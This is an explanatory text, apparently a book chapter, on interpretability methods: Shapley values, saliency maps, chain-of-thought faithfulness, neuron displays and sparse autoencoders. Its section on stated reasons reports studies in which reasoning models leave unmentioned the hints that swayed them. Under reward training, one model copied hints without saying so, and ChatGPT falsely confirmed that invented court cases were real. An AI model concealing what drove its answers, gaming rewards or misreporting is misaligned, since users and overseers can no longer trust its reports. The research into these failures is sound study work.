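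**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in the set S keep their real values and all the others take baseline values. The Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The method starts with every input at its baseline value and switches the inputs to their real values one at a time. Input i's score is the change in the output when input i is switched, averaged over every possible order.

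According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), only Shapley values have all four of these properties: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, inputs with identical effects get identical scores, an input that never affects the output gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, each input's score is its weight times its difference from the average. For example, if each year of work experience adds 2 points, and an applicant has 7 years where the average is 4, experience gets 2 × (7 − 4) = 6 points.

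Shapley values are hard to calculate exactly because the number of sets doubles with every input and passes a billion at 30 inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general. The popular program SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets. It usually replaces the inputs left out of a set with values from a background dataset and averages the model's outputs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces differences between explanations of the same case to the sampled sets, the background data and the retraining of the model.

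**Gradient saliency** measures sensitivity directly. After the network has processed a photograph, a backward pass calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the score S for the chosen answer:

saliency of pixel i = |∂S / ∂x_i|

For a colour photograph, the program takes the largest of the three values at each position and displays the result as a heatmap. One backward pass covers every pixel, so the method needs little computation. The maps are often speckled because the gradient of a deep network can change abruptly between very similar images. SmoothGrad reduces the speckling by adding random noise to several copies of the photograph, for example 25, and averaging their maps.

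**Integrated gradients** turns sensitivities into shares. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the savings example, if savings are measured in units of €10,000, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct share of 1. The choice of baseline greatly affects the shares. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit however much the network relies on them, which is a problem for a classifier of dark moles.

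### One explanation for two rules

Two banks ask whether an applicant has a steady job (x₁ = 1) and a guarantor (x₂ = 1). One bank lends only to applicants who have both (logical AND), and the other lends to anyone who has at least one (logical OR). An applicant with both, (1,1), gets a loan from either bank. The baseline is an applicant with neither, (0,0), whom both banks refuse.

With two inputs, both weights in the Shapley formula are ½, so the job's value is the average of the change it makes when added first and the change it makes when added after the guarantor.

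AND: φ₁ = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 0.5

OR: φ₁ = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.5

The guarantor's value is the same by symmetry, so each bank's decision gets the explanation "half job, half guarantor". But if the guarantor withdraws, the AND bank refuses the loan and the OR bank still grants it.

The table shows the results of the other methods. The gradient methods need outputs between 0 and 1, so the table uses x₁x₂ for AND and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for OR, which match the rules at all four corners.

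| Method | Scores for AND | Scores for OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, with all four combinations weighted equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Occlusion and the gradient do distinguish the banks, but a reader could take their zeros for OR to mean that neither the job nor the guarantor matters, when an applicant who lost both would be refused the loan. Each rule consists of four outputs, and two scores can't preserve them all. A developer can print all four outputs for two inputs, but printing every output for 30 inputs is impossible. People therefore want a summary, which leaves out far more for 30 inputs than for two.

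### Language models behind an interface

Developers who build on another company's language model usually can't calculate gradients, and the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A changed answer after a changed word may therefore be chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with this by comparing whole sets of answers. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, works as follows:

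1. Replace one token of the prompt with a close neighbour, meaning a token with a similar list of numbers in an embedding model.
2. Collect many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one.
3. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so that two wordings of the same advice count as close.
4. Calculate twice the average distance between an original and an altered answer, and subtract the average distance within each set. The result is near zero if the change made no difference.
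5. Repeat for several neighbours and every token, and shade the prompt by the averages.

In one example, a model's legal advice depended heavily on the name of the person involved, which should have been irrelevant. The method in effect runs an invariance test on every word, and the developer decides afterwards which words should not have mattered.

The evidence that the method works is still thin. Rauba and colleagues' examples have no known right answers. When they ranked the words of a prompt by importance for seven models, the correlation between the rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. They take this to show that the method detects real differences between models, but noise would also produce low correlations. In a medical example, none of the five most important words had a statistically significant effect. They conclude that the model is stable,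 but a small sample of answers could give the same result for an unstable model.

Cost limits the sample size, since testing 200 tokens with five neighbours each and 20 answers per neighbour means paying for 20,000 answers. The method also changes one token at a time, so it has the same weakness that occlusion has with the OR bank. If a prompt mentions a patient's allergy twice, changing only one mention may have no effect.

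### Does the heatmap depend on the network?

A heatmap that highlights the bird in a photograph may not show what an image classifier has learned, because a program that only traces outlines would highlight the bird too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the pixels. This destroys what the network learned, so heatmaps that stay the same can't be showing it.

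Gradient saliency and GradCAM, which highlights regions where activations in a late layer raise the score, both passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produces unusually sharp pictures. It failed because those pictures hardly changed even when every weight was random.

Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The bird remained recognisable after several steps, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, were scrambled almost at once. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), also found that the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was random. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by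 the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels therefore tend to get large scores whatever the weights are, so the photograph remains visible in the picture of the scores.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training examples. These networks had learned nothing general about the digit 0, but their integrated-gradients maps for an image of a 0 still resembled a 0.

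A method that fails these checks is useless for debugging, but passing them doesn't show that a method is useful, because a program that used the weights only to generate a random pattern would also pass.

### The impossibility theorem

Even a method that depends on the weights may not answer the developer's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider questions about how a model behaves near a particular input, such as whether a higher income would raise this applicant's score. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

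The theorem makes two assumptions. The input must be able to vary around its current value, with at least some of the baseline lying outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. And the set of models under consideration must be rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The theorem then states that, for any rule that uses an input's score to decide between two possible behaviours,

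specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In this formula, sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Both are for the worst case among the possible models. A coin toss gives ½ for each, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

An example with a single input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the applicant's value 1. Model A's score equals the input, so it keeps rising past the applicant's value. Model B's score rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point, falls to 1 at the applicant's value, and keeps falling. Both models score the applicant 1 point above the baseline, so a complete method must give the input an attribution of 1 in both cases. Yet a slightly higher value would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B. The attribution depends on the model's score at the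 distant baseline, while the effect of a small change depends on how the score varies near the applicant's value.

A worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested how well each method predicted whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods because the experiment tested individual pixels, while a developer usually asks about a region, such as a ruler, that covers thousands of them.

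They suggest the cruder approach of changing the inputs in question many times and observing the output. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would reveal over 90 per cent of real dependences without a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together.

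### The reply: ask a narrower question

Attribution can still be reliable in many cases despite the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly shows whether a model is sensitive to an input within a small enough neighbourhood. If the model is a weighted sum, all the common methods describe it correctly.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study the cases between these easy ones and the impossible ones in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already rules out. If a model could be any smooth function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because the function could turn sharply just beside that point. But suppose the slope at the applicant's value is 2 and can change by at most 1 for each unit of distance.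 The slope must then be at least 1 for a whole unit in either direction, so a higher value within that range must raise the score. SHAP is also informative for decision trees with only a few splits. Developers can rarely guarantee such limits for a large network.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses SHAP to examine a model that predicts heart disease. In one example, a plot of similar patients shows that the SHAP values for age rise with age, so the doctor might assume that the model would give an older patient a higher risk. For the patient in question, the predicted risk actually falls as age increases. Changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which the plot for age doesn't show.

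The proposed card adds a band to the plot. The program takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age while holding everything else fixed, and draws the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the plot in the natural way if the band is narrow, but the plot is misleading if the band is wide. This is a sensible repair, but it also supports much of the critics' point, because the program produces the band by running the model on altered inputs, which is a behavioural test.

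In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) compare explanations to ordinary statistics. An average exam mark of 50 could mean that everyone got 50, or that half the class got 0 and the other half 100. The average is correct either way, and useful to someone who knows what it leaves out. Shapley values of 0.5 for the AND and OR banks are correct in the same sense. They argue that developers ask a vague question, "which inputs are important?", while each method answers a different, precise one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Most of the methods could still be correct, but a developer can't choose between them without first deciding which question to ask.

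Other recent work is more critical. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs small models with two inputs whose SHAP scores are misleading even when calculated exactly, so better sampling would not help. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete if the inputs are correlated. Suppose that income and tax paid carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a network that relies on income, and the next may produce an equally accurate one that relies on tax. To be right about both networks, a ranking must either change from one to the other or leave income and tax unranked. This problem does not arise when explaining one fixed network, but a report that "income matters most" may be out of date after the next retraining.

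Attribution is therefore most useful to developers for suggesting what to test. The heatmaps that exposed the faulty detector of raised cheeks did this well. Trials with planted faults can determine whether people find more faults with attributions than without them.

### The model's stated reasons

A language model can also produce an explanation of its output in words. Sarkar argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) that such an explanation is just another output. The model generates it by the same next-token procedure as the answer, and nothing in that procedure ensures that the explanation describes how the answer came about. For example, ChatGPT invented court cases that New York lawyers cited, and when the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, it answered that they were.

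Sarkar goes further and says that a model cannot explain its answer accurately if it has no access to information about how it produced that answer. It is doubtful that a transformer lacks this access. While it writes the explanation, its attention layers can draw on activations from the positions where it wrote the answer, and those activations contain more information than the words alone. Experiments are needed to test whether the model uses that information accurately in its explanation.

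Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterward, this reasoning can influence the answer, but it may not mention everything else that did. Researchers call the reasoning faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the answer.

Checking this directly would require knowing what the model computed. Researchers usually avoid the problem by adding a cue to the prompt that is known to affect the answer and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it, as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains. In the largest recent experiment of this kind, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models with public weights 498 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor had given the answer, that the model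 had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that it came from a leaked answer key, and that the automatic grader expected it. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged its dependence on the hint.

It did so in 69.7 per cent of the influenced cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. The type of hint also mattered:

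| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key | 79.4% |

The models thus tended to mention hints that looked like cheating and to leave out social pressure. In one respect, a developer would prefer the opposite, because a user's opinion influences a chatbot far more often than a stolen answer key does.

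These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a procedure that first searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other judge models. This raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent and gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. If the reasoning reads "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then reaches B by a bad argument, the keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. Chen and colleagues' earlier experiment, which Young set out to extend, found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and changes to the model may explain the difference. Some of the cases counted as influenced may also be coincidences, because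 a model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason will sometimes land on the hinted one. Comparisons between models with the same hints and judge are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Users often see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the reasoning. By a keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of influenced cases and the answer in about 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The companion study *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models mentioned the hint only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of influenced cases, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. The counts alone don't establish this, because a short answer omits most of the reasoning, including harmless parts. Either way, a developer who wants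 to know what influenced an answer should read the reasoning.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which a model used a clearly illogical step to reach an answer and presented that step as sound. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was shown its own solutions in a separate conversation, it flagged an illogical step in all 13 confirmed cases. The paper presents this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But the model also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, which weakens this evidence.

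Training can make the omissions worse. In an experiment from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model practised arithmetic problems that came with hints. Because 75 per cent of the hints were correct, the model could usually earn a reward by copying the hint without doing any arithmetic. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them in its reasoning. Changes to the training procedure made the reasoning more explicit about the hint, and one of them also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong. This is encouraging, but the hint was a single known shortcut, and developers don't usually know which shortcuts a model has found.

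Reasoning can be useful for finding faults even if it is incomplete. If it mentioned an improper influence 70 per cent of the time, independently in each case, the chance of no mention in ten cases would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The independence assumption is risky because rates vary by hint type. StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged a hint presented as its own earlier answer in only 13.9 per cent of cases, so ten such cases would pass without any acknowledgement more than a fifth of the time. A mention of an improper influence is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is poor evidence that the influence is absent.

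A developer can test a stated reason the same way as an attribution. If a model refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason, the developer can raise the income and run the model again. If the model now grants the loan, income mattered. If it still refuses, the stated reason may be false, or a second reason, such as a short credit history, may also have been enough for a refusal. To find out which, the developer has to change the credit history too, both on its own and together with the income.

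## Displaying neurons and learned features

Attributions and stated reasons link a model's output to its input. A developer who owns the model can also record what it computes in between, but the record for a single input isn't very informative, since a layer with 100 neurons produces 100 unlabeled numbers. Developers interpret these numbers by comparing the activations for many inputs or by searching for the inputs that make one activation large.

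### Tables of activations

In *ACTIVIS*, Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) describe a display they designed with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook and added to the company's machine-learning platform. The display is a table with a column for each neuron in a layer and a row for each group of inputs. A darker cell means the neuron's average activation for that group is higher. Every class has a row by default, and developers can add rows for single inputs or other groups, such as all texts that contain a certain phrase.

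A column that is blank in every row belongs to a dead neuron. Under the common rule that changes negative sums to zero, a neuron whose sum is negative for every input always has an activation of 0. Its gradient is then zero too, so training stops adjusting its weights. If a whole layer is dead, later layers receive only zeros from it, and the network gives the same output for every input unless some connection bypasses that layer. Kahng and colleagues watched three Facebook employees use the tool on their own models. One, a data scientist, noticed that some neurons never activated and that some texts with very different content produced similar activations, and decided to change the training settings. The sessions lasted an hour, which was too short to learn whether the change helped.

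Two rows that look alike suggest that the layer doesn't separate the two classes. This is a fault only near the output, because earlier layers often mix classes that later layers separate. The table also shows averages, which can hide differences within a class. ActiVis therefore adds a map that shows each input as a dot and places inputs with similar activations close together.

In the paper's main scenario, a network sorts questions into six types and often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for a description. Many of the misclassified questions begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" The developer adds a row for all questions that begin this way, sees no pattern in it, and concludes that the network may not have learned to distinguish the different uses of "What is". The row alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because it averages over several question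 types and would look blurred even if the network separated them perfectly. Splitting the row by question type and comparing the parts would show whether the network distinguishes them.

*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) extends this kind of display to a whole project. The developer starts from a family tree of models, opens one model to see its layers, and opens a layer to see its most active neurons and largest weights. The tool colours layers by statistics such as variance and skew, so the developer can spot unusual layers before plotting them. A single spike at zero in a histogram of a layer's activations means the layer is dead.

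Developers can find these faults without knowing what any neuron represents, but they need to interpret individual neurons to discover that a skin-cancer classifier has learned to detect rulers.

### The inputs that excite a neuron most

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to run the network on a large collection of inputs and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. If the top twenty photographs all contain a ruler, the developer labels the neuron "ruler" and has a reason to test the classifier on photographs with and without rulers.

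The top twenty out of a million photographs show little about how the neuron behaves on the rest. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a neuron in a language model that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and less strongly to other voyages and to steam engines. A developer who set an alarm on this neuron with a low threshold would get alerts about steam engines too. The top examples also depend on which photographs are in the collection. If none contains a ruler, a ruler neuron's top examples will show something else, perhaps striped shirts.

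How much this matters depends on whether weaker activations have much effect on the network's output. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons in one large language model have most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. (Neurons in current language models can have negative as well as positive activations.) This suggests that a display loses little by omitting the middle of the range, but the top 3 per cent of a million activations is 30,000, so a display of twenty examples still leaves out nearly all the influential ones. A better display samples examples at several strengths, both positive and negative.

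### Images optimised to excite a neuron

Feature visualisation creates an image instead of choosing one from a collection. A program starts from random noise and alters the pixels step by step, as in adversarial search, but with the aim of raising the neuron's activation a(x):

x* = the image x that maximises a(x)

In practice the program also favours smooth, natural-looking images. The advantage over top examples is that the result doesn't depend on what a collection contains. If an image optimised for the output "cancerous" showed the markings of a ruler, the developer would learn of the fault even if no test photograph contained a ruler.

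In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that images optimised to activate a unit can have nothing to do with how a network handles photographs. They added a small circuit to each unit in the last layer of an image classifier. Part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, with 99.49 per cent accuracy. For a photograph, the circuit outputs the original unit's response, for example to feathers, but for a synthetic image it outputs the response of a different unit, such as the one for doughnuts. The optimised image for "feather" is then a doughnut, while accuracy on photographs falls only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a second network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same optimised image without changing the network's accuracy.

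Someone has to build such a circuit on purpose, so it mainly concerns outside auditors who don't trust the developer. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an ordinary network, comparing its activations for an optimised image of a class with those for photographs of the same class, layer by layer. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the optimised image were about as similar to those for photographs of unrelated classes as to those for photographs of its own class. The image activated the right unit at the end, but the network processed it in a largely different way from the photographs.

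They also proved that, for neural networks in general, the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations don't reveal how it responds to anything else. Two neurons that each receive two pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), show why:

A = 0.99 × first pixel + 0.01 × second pixel

B = 0.01 × first pixel + 0.99 × second pixel

Neurons A and B both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their optimised images are identical. But when only the first pixel is white, A's activation is 0.99 and B's is 0.01. The proof shows that visualisations aren't guaranteed to reveal how a neuron responds to other inputs, though they may still be informative for many real neurons. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to generate ideas rather than confirm them, and always alongside real examples.

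An activation atlas summarises a whole layer in one picture. A program records the layer's activations for a very large number of images, arranges them on a flat map with similar activations close together, and divides the map into a grid. It then averages the activations in each cell and optimises an image to produce that average. A developer can see which visual themes the layer distinguishes and which lie between two classes. In a cancer classifier's atlas, ruler markings in the region that favours "cancerous" would be a warning sign. An atlas combines averaging with optimised images, so it has the weaknesses of both.

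### Polysemantic neurons

All these displays are easiest to use when one label fits each neuron, but many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the best-known case, which Anthropic (2023) cites, a neuron in an image classifier responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If its top examples happen to be cats, the developer will label it "cat face" and misread it whenever it responds to a car. Listing both meanings helps only partly, because a high activation still doesn't indicate which of the two is present.

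The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can measure each feature by multiplying the activations by the matching numbers in its direction and adding the results. The sum is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, and changing negative sums to zero gives the right answer. If the first two features are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the sum for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well as long as few features are present at once. But all three features affect the first neuron, so no single label fits it.

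### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that developers train to undo this mixing. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out, the first half, the encoder, turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU is the rule that changes negative numbers to zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from z:

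x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and together the columns form a dictionary of candidate features. The numbers in z give the amount of each feature in the activations. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures the error in rebuilding x. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the entries in z multiplied by a constant λ. For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can rebuild the activations perfectly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is lower for the single feature, at 5λ rather than 7λ.

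The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate that feature. With the third direction alone, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest when z is 5 − λ/2. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries.

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, each dictionary had 73,728 features for a layer's 2,304 activations, and training each autoencoder took about 12 hours on one processor. Anthropic's 2023 study used a model with a single layer. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model.

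Researchers use language models to label features because 73,728 are too many to label by hand. A program collects passages in which a feature is active and asks a language model for a short description. It then scores the description by how well a model can use it to predict the feature's activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three scoring methods. In simulation, the model predicts the feature's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, the model picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Researchers often prefer detection and fuzzing because simulation takes a lot of computation.

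### From "it fires on rulers" to "it represents rulers"

Labels for both neurons and learned features depend on the inference that if a unit fires on X, it represents X. This inference can be wrong even when the unit does fire on X.

One reason is that the unit may often fire without X. Suppose a unit fires on 99 per cent of photographs with a ruler and on 1 per cent of those without. If one photograph in 100 contains a ruler, half of the photographs on which the unit fires contain no ruler. A developer who looks only at pictures of rulers would not notice this. Developers can catch it by checking the unit on ordinary inputs and on near misses, such as photographs of measuring tapes, barcodes and hairs.

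The unit may also reflect the input more than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues tested for this by randomising the network, as Adebayo and colleagues had done to test heatmaps. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest model, so the scores carried some information there.

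A random network can score well because it still gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations. An autoencoder can easily find a feature that fires on "Tuesday", and the label "Tuesday" will be correct even though it doesn't describe anything the network learned. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's starting numbers with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

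Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks using another measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of features for topics or ideas, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few tokens. Developers should therefore give more weight to a feature that fires on many different phrasings of a threat than to one that fires on a single word, even if both labels get the same score.

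Korznikov and colleagues found a further problem, which also affects trained networks. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time. Some features appeared often and others very rarely. Four leading types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a problem for quality assurance because a feature for an unusual fault, such as a secret phrase that switches off a safety rule, is likely to be rare.

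They then trained autoencoders on real language models with one part fixed at random values or kept close to them. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 in a test of targeted edits to the model. A developer therefore can't tell from a score of 0.90 that an autoencoder's features are the network's own. The result doesn't show that a normal autoencoder's features are arbitrary, though, because the partly random versions could still learn a good deal. In all of them some other part trained freely, and in one of them each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point.

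Even a unit that passes all these checks may have no effect on the output. To find out, a developer has to change its activation and see whether the output changes.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because interpreting neurons had seemed hopeless. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 the median neuron in Anthropic's study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that in a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

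In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found a flaw in earlier comparisons of neurons and autoencoder features. The part of each transformer layer that works on each token position separately first computes its neurons' activations. It then multiplies each activation by that neuron's output vector, a fixed list of numbers, and adds all the results to the residual stream. Earlier studies had compared autoencoder features with the sum of these results, which mixes the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves.

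Their task was to choose the right verb, such as "are" and not "is" after "The parents". They kept a small set of neurons working normally, set all the others to their average activations, and calculated

faithfulness = (score with the set − score with none) ÷ (score of the full model − score with none)

where the score is how strongly the model favours the right verb over the wrong one. If the full model scores 4, the model with every neuron at its average scores 0, and the model with only the chosen set scores 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons brought it close to 1. Using activations in place of the sums had made the sets about 100 times smaller, and a better way of choosing neurons then brought them level with autoencoder features. This is good evidence that a few neurons can carry a piece of grammar in four types of simple sentence.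 It leaves open whether those neurons have readable labels, or whether less tidy behaviour is as compact.

In October, Cammarata made a much broader claim. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so most neurons count twice. Cammarata also reinterpreted the evidence for superposition in image classifiers. In a famous example that Cammarata had helped discover, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. According to the essay, no later neuron does. Changing the network's architecture while keeping its size and training data the same also made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer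 easy to interpret, where almost none had been before.

Whether a neuron has one job or several depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures develop step by step during training, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with the cut-off for weak activations and with how broadly one defines a job. Someone who has traced a neuron's history can understand its mixture, but a developer who had labelled this neuron "iy" would still be surprised when it fired on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence of letters.

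In November, Tigges and colleagues took more systematic measurements of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router sends each token to only a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though some were polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternatives were random text.

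That figure is less impressive for a developer who wants to know when a neuron will fire in ordinary use. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in 100, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. The neuron would not fire in about five out of six passages the judge picked out. Random text is also easy to tell apart from text that makes the neuron fire. With the description "ships", a judge could distinguish a passage about the *Titanic* from a cake recipe, but not from a story about a ferry.

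A group that posts as inneratom-ai challenged the claim of sparsity in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). It measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the error may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that do not use a mixture of experts, by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1. In the model that Goodfire tested, the share of active neurons kept was about 18 per cent rather than 7.8 per cent once the group counted a shared expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

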